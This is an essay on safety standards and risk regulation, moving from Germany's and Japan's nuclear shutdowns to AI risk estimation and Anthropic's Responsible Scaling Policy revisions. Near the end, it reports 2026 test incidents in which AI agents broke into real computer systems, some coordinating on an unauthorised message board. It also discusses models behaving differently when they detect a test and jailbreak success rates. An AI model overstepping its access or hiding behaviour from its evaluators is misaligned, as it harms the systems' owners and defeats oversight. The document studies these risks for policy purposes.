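Germany closed eleven of its seventeen reactors between 2011 and 2019. To study the consequences, Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants, along with demand, weather and fuel prices. They used it to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open (Jarvis 2020, *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation*).

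The closures removed an average of 56 TWh of nuclear power a year. Coal plants replaced about 23.5 TWh of this, net imports 14, and gas and oil about 8. The economists assumed that the closures also led to an average of 15 TWh more wind and solar power a year.

They then used each plant's reported emissions to estimate the deaths from the extra pollution, and got about 700 a year. A second method, using air-quality monitor readings, gave fewer than 400. Jarvis prefers the first because it covers more pollutants. As a rough check, multiplying the extra coal, gas and oil power by the rates in the table gives about 630 deaths.

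The closures cost Germany about €3 billion a year on balance, mostly because of the deaths, which the economists valued at €2.56 million each. They estimated that the closures reduced the costs of accident risk and nuclear waste by only about €0.2 billion a year. *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), the version published two years later, puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

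If German reactors were as risky as the world average, the danger of a major accident was too small to justify the closures on expected cost alone. Jarvis assumes that the reactors would otherwise have run until 2032, which makes the total cost about €63 billion over 21 years. An accident as bad as Fukushima might cost €640 billion, so the closures would break even if they prevented a 10% chance of one. He cites an estimate that the world has a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years, and Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors. At the average risk, Germany's chance of an accident over 21 years was between 0.4% and 1%, so an accident there would have had to cost 10 to 25 times as much as Fukushima for the closures to break even. A government that strongly wanted to avoid large disasters might still have closed the reactors, but doing so would have caused many ordinary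 deaths.

Other estimates of the deaths differ widely. An earlier version of the German study gave 1,100 a year, according to Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* puts the total at 5,800, while the campaign group WePlanet, in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), puts it at 24,000. The number of deaths depends heavily on how quickly Germany would have built wind and solar power anyway. Berkeley researcher Mark Delucchi told Grist that everyone already knew coal was probably worse than nuclear power, and the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run.

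The German closures were also a political decision about existing plants. Running an existing reactor is cheap, while a new one takes years to build and uses money that could pay for other clean power. The German figures are therefore better evidence of the harm from closing reactors early than of the harm from a standard that discourages new ones.

In Japan, some of the harm came from higher electricity prices. All the country's reactors had stopped within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, and utilities bought expensive imported fuel instead. Before the accident, nuclear power had supplied between none and 44% of a region's electricity, so price increases ranged from about 15% in the Chugoku region to 38% in the Tokyo region. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) uses these differences to study electricity use and deaths in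 21 large cities.

They found that a 10% rise in price cut household electricity use by about 3%, and that freezing weather killed more people where electricity had become more expensive. Most Japanese homes use electric heating, so people probably heated their homes less. The researchers estimate that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in these cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities have 28% of Japan's population, and if people elsewhere responded the same way, the national total was over 4,500.

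The national figure is less certain than the figure for the cities because winters vary widely across Japan. The Hokkaido region averaged about 2,000 freezing hours a year, compared with 43 in the Tokyo region. High oil prices also contributed to the rise in electricity prices, so stopping the reactors may not explain all of it.

Neidell and colleagues compare their estimate of deaths from the shutdown with the accident's own toll, which they give as 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The relevant comparison is with the future deaths the shutdown prevented, because stopping the other reactors couldn't undo an accident that had already happened. To prevent as many deaths as they estimate it caused, the shutdown would have had to avert more than three further accidents of that size in four years.

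The government also urged people to save electricity, and He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, found that these campaigns increased deaths, particularly on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Bloomberg's *Power Conservation May Lead to Higher Mortality Risk, Study Says* gives their estimate as about 7,710 deaths a year. Neidell and colleagues found no clear effect of prices in hot weather, so the two studies seem to describe different ways an electricity shortage can cause deaths. Even without the reactors, the government could probably have prevented some of these deaths, for example by helping older people pay for heating and cooling.

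### Why regulators are stricter about new risks

In *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers* (1983), an article in the magazine *Regulation*, the lawyer Peter Huber argued that treating new risks more strictly than old ones often makes people less safe, because it protects old hazards from safer competitors. Some regulators act as exorcists, trying to drive out old risks such as coal mining, driving and dirty air. Others act as gatekeepers, trying to keep out new risks such as nuclear power and artificial food additives. An exorcist usually has to show that something is dangerous before restricting it, while a gatekeeper can wait for the maker to show that it is safe.

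Suppose an old technology kills 5 in 100,000 of its users each year and a new one would kill 3. The regulator that approves new technologies might reject the new one for exceeding a limit of 1 in 100,000, while the regulator responsible for existing technologies lacks the evidence or political support to ban the old one. Each regulator may be doing its job properly, but two more users in every 100,000 die each year than if everyone had switched.

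Uncertainty can make this worse. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a regulator choosing between assumptions that put a risk at 1 in 100,000 and others that put it at 1 in 10,000. Most agencies, they say, would use the higher figure even if it were much less likely to be accurate. If the lower figure has a 90% chance of being right, the expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000, well below the old technology's 5 in 100,000. But a regulator who used only the higher figure would think the new technology was twice as dangerous as the old one.

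There are reasons to treat some new risks more strictly, though. *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* distinguishes private risks, which are fairly local and under people's own control, from public risks, which come from new or complex technologies. A driver can slow down or leave the car at home, but someone living near a chemical plant has less choice. A mass-produced product can also harm many people before anyone notices. But the distinction doesn't justify treating coal pollution more leniently, because people can't easily avoid that either.

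Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, collected cases in which efforts to reduce one risk created another. They call the risk that a policy aims to reduce the target risk, and any risk that it increases a countervailing risk. They classify these trade-offs by whether the new harm is of the same kind and whether it falls on the same people:

| Their term | Kind of harm | Who bears it | Example |
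|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same people | Farmers replace a banned pesticide with another that causes the same cancer in consumers |
| Risk transfer | Same | Other people | Early airbags save adults in crashes but kill some children |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same people | Households escape a reactor risk but can't afford to heat their homes |
| Risk transformation | Different | Other people | Removing asbestos protects a building's occupants but injures workers |

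A regulator who only added up deaths would treat all four cases alike. Airbags that save 50 adults and kill 10 children save 40 lives on net, but that total doesn't settle whether the trade-off is fair, and engineers may be able to redesign the airbag so that saving the adults doesn't kill children.

Companies can also misuse this kind of analysis, since almost any rule might increase some risk somewhere. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of the book, Esty reported that many environmentalists thought risk analysis got in the way of regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency had even dropped risk from its guiding principles. The environmentalists' worry is reasonable if an opponent can delay a rule just by suggesting a countervailing risk. Delaying a rule would be harder if the opponent had to estimate the size of that risk, as the German and Japanese studies did.

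### Driverless cars and breast screening

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. They compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The more permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all of the hundreds of possible futures they modelled. Over several decades, it often saved more than half a million.

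Self-driving cars would save few lives at first. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, so cars that were 10% safer and did a tenth of the driving would save about 400 lives a year. Most of the benefit comes later, if early release helps the cars improve and spread sooner. A series of early deaths could slow both by turning the public against the cars.

Waymo's driverless cars now seem to be well past the 10% mark. Its researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Over 127 million miles, up to September 2025, the company reports a reduction of about 90%. These figures come from Waymo itself and cover only the cities where it operates, so they don't show that other companies' cars are as safe.

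Proving that the cars cause fewer deaths takes longer. US road crashes kill roughly 1.25 people per 100 million miles driven, so a company would need about 240 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate. It can hardly drive that far without using public roads. A regulator who demanded this proof before allowing the cars on public roads would prevent the company from collecting the evidence.

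Medicine can test a new system against the old one more directly. In a Swedish trial published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to breast screening in which radiologists used AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

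If a region's women had 1,000 breast cancers, the AI-supported method would find about 67 more of them at screening. Not all of these extra detections would save lives, because screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm and others that doctors could have treated just as well later. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often more dangerous, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Still, a health service that can't find enough radiologists could justify using AI without proof of fewer deaths, if it knew that the new method finds at least as many cancers and doesn't make doctors miss dangerous ones.

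### Can a frontier model pass the same test?

Driverless cars and AI-supported screening each have a narrow use, a known rival and a harm that researchers can measure. A frontier model can write software, give medical advice and help someone plan an attack. Nobody can say that it is safer than "the alternative", because it has a different alternative in each use and sometimes none at all. Before relaxing a standard because a system is a safer substitute, a regulator could ask:

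- What will people stop using, and how much of it?
- Does the new system cause less harm at the same task under real conditions?
- Could it also cause a disaster that the old system couldn't?
- Could a milder restriction keep most of the benefit?

Screening software does well on all of these. Driverless cars do fairly well, although a faulty software update could affect thousands of cars at once, which can't happen with human drivers. Nuclear power has a small chance of a very large accident, but its record is so much better than coal's that it would still be safer even after a disaster on the scale of Banqiao.

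A frontier model could fail a safety standard because it might cause a disaster, even if its everyday benefits were very large. A model that saved 40,000 lives a year, about as many as die on American roads, would do more expected harm than good if it also had a yearly chance of more than 1 in 200,000 of killing everyone. No trial could detect a risk that small, and a regulator could not estimate it by counting the lives saved.

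A regulator can still judge particular uses separately. A company that builds a screening tool on a frontier model could compare it with two radiologists and get it approved for hospitals. That approval would have no bearing on whether the public should be able to ask the underlying model about pathogens. The company also couldn't justify dropping its biological safeguards by pointing to the cancers the tool finds, because the tool could still find them with the safeguards in place. The benefits of medical AI count against a safeguard only if the safeguard blocks or delays them.

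### When withholding a model could cost safety

Cybersecurity is probably the clearest case where withholding a frontier model could itself be dangerous. A model that can break into a company's network can also find the software flaws that make this possible, so that maintainers can fix them. If regulators keep such a model from everyone, attackers may find the same flaws first with other tools.

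Suppose a new model could find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Without the model, attackers would find 200 of them. If the developer released it to everyone at the same time, maintainers would fix 700 before attackers could use them. If maintainers got it a few months early, they would fix 900, and without a public release attackers would find only 20 of the remaining 100.

| Invented case: what the developer does | Flaws that attackers can use |
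|---|---|
| Withholds the model from everyone | 200 |
| Releases it to everyone at once | 300 |
| Gives it to maintainers first, then releases it | 100 |
| Gives it only to maintainers | 20 |

In this example, withholding the model from everyone is safer than releasing it immediately but much worse than either kind of early access. This ranking depends on the figures. If attackers could find only 10 of the flaws without the model, withholding it would be better than giving maintainers access first and everyone else access later. Early access would also achieve less if maintainers were slow to fix the flaws they found or users were slow to install the updates.

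Limiting access to defenders requires someone to decide who counts as one, and small volunteer projects that maintain important software might be left out. A person with access could also leak what the model finds. Limiting access also wouldn't do much about the risk that the model escapes human control, because the developer would still be running it. A regulator worried mainly about criminals could allow defensive use while forbidding public release, but one worried mainly about loss of control would need to know whether the developer could safely run the model at all.

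## Can AI risk be estimated well enough to compare with a limit?

A risk limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a model exceeds it. Nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of a reactor accident since the 1970s, and several research groups are now trying to do something similar for AI.

### How engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident

Severe reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability from past accidents, so they calculate it from smaller failures that happen often enough to count. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. The study used event trees, which start with something going wrong and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. It also used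 fault trees, which start with a failure and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every 20 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 1 time in 100. If both fail, the operators have a few hours to restore power before the core overheats, and they fail 1 time in 10. The yearly chance of core damage from this chain of events is:

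**1/20 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 2 million**

Engineers can get most of these figures from tests and maintenance records, as long as the equipment and conditions stay much the same. But the multiplication also assumes that the two generators fail independently. Suppose a flood that comes once in 1,000 years would cut the outside power and disable both generators. With the same operators, the flood alone gives a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, so leaving it out makes the estimate about 200 times too low. Something like this happened at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators at once.

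The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Commercial reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so that rate implies about one such accident. Three major ones have occurred, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, damaging five reactor cores. If the study's figure were right for every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%. The estimate was probably too low, perhaps by a factor of three to five, but with so few accidents the true rate remains uncertain. The study also examined only two plants, both American, and Chernobyl had a very different design.

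The study did better at identifying which accidents mattered most. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island involved a valve that stuck open and operators who misunderstood what was happening.

### Adapting the method to AI

Engineers can list most of the ways a pump might fail, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system, because people use it in so many ways and its abilities change quickly. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to make the search for dangers more systematic. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools it can use and the areas of life it could affect, and ask how each could lead to harm, either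 because the system is good at something or because it is bad at it. They then trace the steps between the system and the harm in both directions.

To estimate how likely a harmful scenario is, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a short formula, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* quotes:

**Chance of harm = chance the capability exists × chance someone misuses it × chance the misuse causes harm**

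Multiplying chances of 50%, 2% and 1%, for example, gives an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000. Assessors seldom know the exact figures, so they choose broad bands. But multiplying the estimates increases the uncertainty. If each of the three figures could be three times too high or too low, the result could be 27 times too high or too low.

Campos and colleagues proposed a framework in 2025 that connects such estimates to decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. A company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then pairs measurable signs of danger with measurable standards for its safeguards. For example, once an AI model could complete a certain simulated cyberattack, attempts to get around its safeguards might have to fail at least 99% of the time. The company would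 need a risk model to show that this standard keeps the remaining risk below its limit, and would have to pause if it couldn't meet the standard. The framework is sensible, but the risk model it depends on still has to be built.

Researchers at SaferAI, a French organisation that works on AI risk management, have gone furthest in building one. Their early pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), covered a single step of a cyberattack. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating and deploying working malware without AI. They then described the hardest test problem an imaginary AI model could solve, and asked how much the model would help the group.

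The experts estimated that the models of the time would raise the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest problems would raise it to 40–65%. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding what was asked. The other five had worked in two groups, which disagreed. On the fourth of five problems, the three experts in one group gave answers of 55% to 60%, while the two in the other both said 33%. The first group thought a model able to solve such problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought real attacks are much messier than test problems.

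### From a test score to an estimated loss

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to nine complete attack scenarios. In one of them, criminals break into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copy its data, encrypt its computers and demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated the yearly loss without AI. They assumed that 10 criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these figures gives $102 million a year.

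They compared part of this estimate with outside data. If every criminal in this business earned as much as those in the scenario, ransom payments would total about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that a company tracking cryptocurrency payments reported for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated loss, and the rest is the cost of recovering from the attack.

The researchers then estimated how AI changes each figure, using two sets of test problems, Cybench and BountyBench. As of October 2025, the best results they used were 55% of problems solved on Cybench, by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, by an OpenAI coding agent. For each part of the attack, they asked how an AI system with that level of skill would change the number of attackers, their chance of success or the damage. Nine human experts answered these questions for the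 ransomware scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, answered them for all nine scenarios.

The table uses the most likely values from the simulated experts. The number of attacks per group is held at 200 for simplicity.

| Ransomware against small companies | Without AI | With AI systems of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 |
| Attacks per group each year | 200 | 200 |
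| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | about 11% |
| Loss per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.9 million |
| Yearly loss | $102 million | about $240 million |

On these figures, AI more than doubles the loss. But multiplying the most likely values gives only a rough guide. Murray and colleagues instead run 100,000 simulations that draw on the full range of each estimate. Those ranges are very wide. The simulated experts' 90% ranges are about 4 to 58 for the number of criminal groups, 18% to 93% for the chance of getting into the company's network, and 10% to 92% for the chance of then running malicious software there.

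If the errors in all these figures were independent, the top of the range for the yearly loss would be roughly a hundred times the bottom. Even if we knew the exact number of criminal groups, the top would still be more than forty times the bottom. The human experts also expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

Some of the other results seem to reflect faults in the method. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts estimated that AI would reduce the risk, partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original data justified. The tests also became outdated quickly. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, can complete the 32-step simulated attack described earlier, so "current AI" in these estimates means a much weaker generation of models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers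 for decisions, and publish them so that other experts can say which ones seem wrong.

Jackson and colleagues have proposed modeling risk with a Bayesian network, which shows how the factors affect one another and lets assessors update the estimate as evidence arrives. This could account for dependence between the steps of an attack, since a tool that helps an attacker with one step often helps with the next. But the number of possible connections grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five factors to 45 among ten. Most existing AI risk models avoid this problem by assuming that the factors are independent.

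### Why AI is harder to estimate than a reactor

There are few past disasters to learn from. For some harms, such as a mass-casualty biological attack carried out with AI's help, the absence of cases gives only a weak upper bound on the risk. Thirty years without an attack would show with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance was below about 10%. Showing that it was below a limit of 1 in 10,000, at the same confidence, would take about 30,000 years without an attack.

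Cybercrime is common enough to provide data, but Jackson and colleagues note that incident records rarely show whether the attacker used AI. As more attackers use AI routinely, researchers will also find it harder to measure what attacks are like without it.

Failure rates are harder to estimate for AI safeguards than for equipment such as pumps, because attackers look for new ways to get past the safeguards. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that AI developers reported for models released up to July 2025, in which attackers who had ten tries could get past a model's safeguards about half the time. If each try were independent, about 7% of single tries would succeed, and an attacker who made 50 tries would get through 97% of the time. A test that allowed only one try would therefore make the safeguard look much better than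 it is. The success rate had been falling, but a new method of attack could suddenly raise it again.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no dangerous behaviour, it can normally conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. That conclusion doesn't hold if the model behaves well only when it detects a test, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

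Koessler and colleagues describe an incentive to report low numbers, and wide ranges also make it easier for companies to act on it. With a hundredfold range, a company can choose a figure near the bottom without saying anything clearly false.

According to the OECD's account of the Paris discussion, some participants warned against copying the precise limits used in aviation and nuclear power, partly because AI is so new. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. That is a fair point about when to start, and the Reactor Safety Study was useful even though its main figure was probably too low. But the study's engineers could at least test generators and valves that would behave in much the same way the following year.

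### Do the 2026 test intrusions provide usable data?

In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated. In July, OpenAI agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic described four intrusions by its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The test instructions called the environment a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

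These cases show that the chance of such an intrusion isn't negligible. Estimating the rate is harder, because we would need to know how many tests could have led to an intrusion. If Anthropic's four cases came from 100,000 test runs, the rate would be 1 in 25,000. If they came from 1,000 runs that had accidental internet access, it would be 1 in 250. The first rate would help predict how often testing goes wrong, and the second how a model behaves once its isolation fails. Even with an exact count of runs, four cases are so few that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval would be about nine times the lower end.

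The OpenAI case also shows that it can be hard to decide what to count. The 700 agents were in contact with one another, so their actions are closer to one accident than to 700. One event is very little evidence of how often such accidents happen. Companies may also have missed or not disclosed other intrusions.

A rate from these tests also wouldn't apply directly to ordinary use. Developers asked the models to attack computers, which most customers don't do. But customers give models access to real systems on purpose, and use them far more often than testers do.

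The incidents are more useful for estimating one part of a risk model. A developer could search its records for every test in which a model had unintended access to the outside world, then count how often the model used that access, how often it stopped, and how soon anyone noticed. Nuclear regulators collect this kind of information about near misses. If AI companies published it in a common format, later estimates of the risk of losing control of a model would include at least one measured figure.

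### Few companies have a limit to compare with

Even a good estimate would be of little use to most AI companies, because they haven't said how much risk they would accept. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published an assessment of 12 companies' safety frameworks. They scored each one from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria based on Campos and colleagues' framework. The total score gives equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises its decisions.

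| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

Scores were among the lowest for defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For some kinds of misuse, xAI used more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But no company combined a severity with a probability, and the definition in California's law doesn't either.

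The low scores don't prove that the companies manage risk badly. The assessment covers what companies promise in their frameworks, and they may do more or less than they promise. The standard is also deliberately high. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still score only 54%. SaferAI carried out the assessment, helped develop the framework behind the criteria, and contributed to G42's policy, so it isn't a neutral judge of which practices matter. Anthropic's score is for a policy that it replaced in February 2026. The result is still clear on whether the frameworks contain a probability, which anyone can check.

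### What rough estimates can still support

A rough model can help a company choose between safeguards even if the total risk is very uncertain. Suppose one safeguard would halve the chance that ransomware criminals get into a network, and another would reduce the cost of each successful attack by a fifth. The first would cut the expected loss by 50% and the second by 20%, whether there are 4 criminal groups or 58, so the company can rank the safeguards without knowing the number of groups. This works less well for comparing ransomware with biological attacks, because the two estimates have different unknowns.

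A range can also be enough for some decisions. Suppose assessors think a model's yearly chance of causing a disaster is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The model would meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 and fail a limit of 1 in 10 million. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, assessors can't tell whether the model meets it, and the developer would need better evidence or stronger safeguards.

A regulator could handle the uncertain cases by adding a safety margin. If estimates are often ten times too low, it could enforce a limit of 1 in 10,000 by requiring an estimate of no more than 1 in 100,000. The margin would block some models that are safe enough, and it would protect the public only if the errors were usually no larger than tenfold. Regulators could check the size of the errors for ransomware by comparing each year's predictions with the losses that followed. They have no such record for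 loss of control over an AI system, so they would have little basis for choosing between a margin of ten and a margin of 10,000.

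## Have limits on frontier AI tightened or loosened?

If AI had the ratchet that critics see in nuclear power, revisions would nearly always have tightened developers' limits. The record is short because the first company limits date from September 2023. It is fullest for Anthropic, which published the first policy with such limits, has revised it eight times and keeps a log of the changes.

### What Anthropic promised at first

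Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". Before a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards ready or pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this a public commitment not to train or deploy such models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", though Anthropic never gave a figure for an acceptable level.

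The commitment allowed exceptions from the start. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI, the 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made loosening them much easier. Anthropic could now do so if a rival had passed, or would soon pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

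Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's latest rewrite of its policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't match them. Many people missed that provision, and he concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

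The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which still seems to be the latest version, shows movement in both directions:

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full tests every six months instead of three; the ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | New threshold for models that speed up AI research |
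| 2.1 (March 2025) | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for models that help state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | – |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No implied promise to pause | Regular public reports on overall risk |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | – | Anthropic's oversight trust can demand an outside review |
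| 3.4 (July 2026) | Fewer employees see the full risk reports | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts them |

Several of the relaxations came just as a rule started to cause trouble. In 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, and it doubled the interval between rounds. In May 2025, the month it first applied a security standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. On 10 February 2026 it reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models.

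This looks like a company escaping its own rules, but people also tend to discover a rule's faults when they have to apply it. Anthropic says the three-month schedule had made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It argued that insiders mattered little for biological risk, because criminals were more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to steal the model. By February 2026 it was already writing reports on sabotage risk for its most capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. These explanations are reasonable, but Anthropic didn't have to convince anyone outside the company of them.

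### Why Anthropic dropped the implied pause

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep the risk acceptable.

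Anthropic's main argument is that pausing is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped to build better safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

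Anthropic (2026) also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the unclear evidence persuaded few people. It also cited a RAND report that concluded that the highest level of security isn't currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

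The collective-action problem is real, but every developer can use the same argument. If three companies each wait for the other two to commit, none of them will. Anthropic tries to deal with this by promising to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.
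- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

Both promises no longer apply if even one careless rival is close behind. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of being careful. The chance that all four are careful is only 41%, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence of it. Anthropic is also unlikely to have a clear lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The promises therefore bind Anthropic least when competition is closest, which is when it has the strongest incentive to cut corners.

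A third promise applies even if only one competitor acts. If that competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later changed their minds. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which they already thought unlikely. It could keep the promise and use the exit clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something in return. They prefer the third option, but they still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new disclosures.

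They also argue that a company that blames collective action should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since pushed harder for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's. It would also limit how quickly AI companies could use new models to build better ones.

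### What the Risk Reports add

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of the implied pause. Each report covers the company's public models and some it uses only internally. It must estimate the residual risk from each main danger and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model's absolute risk is significant, which makes the drift in marginal-risk baselines easier to see.

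But the reports set no upper limit on risk. Anthropic could conclude that a model's risk is high and release it anyway, as long as it explained why. The reports also give their conclusions in words, which nobody can compare with a numerical limit such as 1 in 10,000 a year. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, concludes in its misalignment section that the expected harm from known problems is "low" and that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely".

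Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it doesn't treat as binding. One was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished this in October 2026, nearly three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. So a company can follow through on a goal even without a penalty for missing it, although Anthropic chose the goal, judged the result, and was only moderately confident of success when it started.

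Self-assessment of this kind is one of Williams and Freund's main complaints. The policy requires an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic has gone somewhat further in practice, giving METR, the independent evaluator, a private version of the August report's section on automated research and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

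According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so METR couldn't show the public much of its reasoning. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up their own work. That may well be true, but the redactions prevent the people best able to disagree with Anthropic from fully explaining why they do.

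### Did costly thresholds discourage companies from declaring them crossed?

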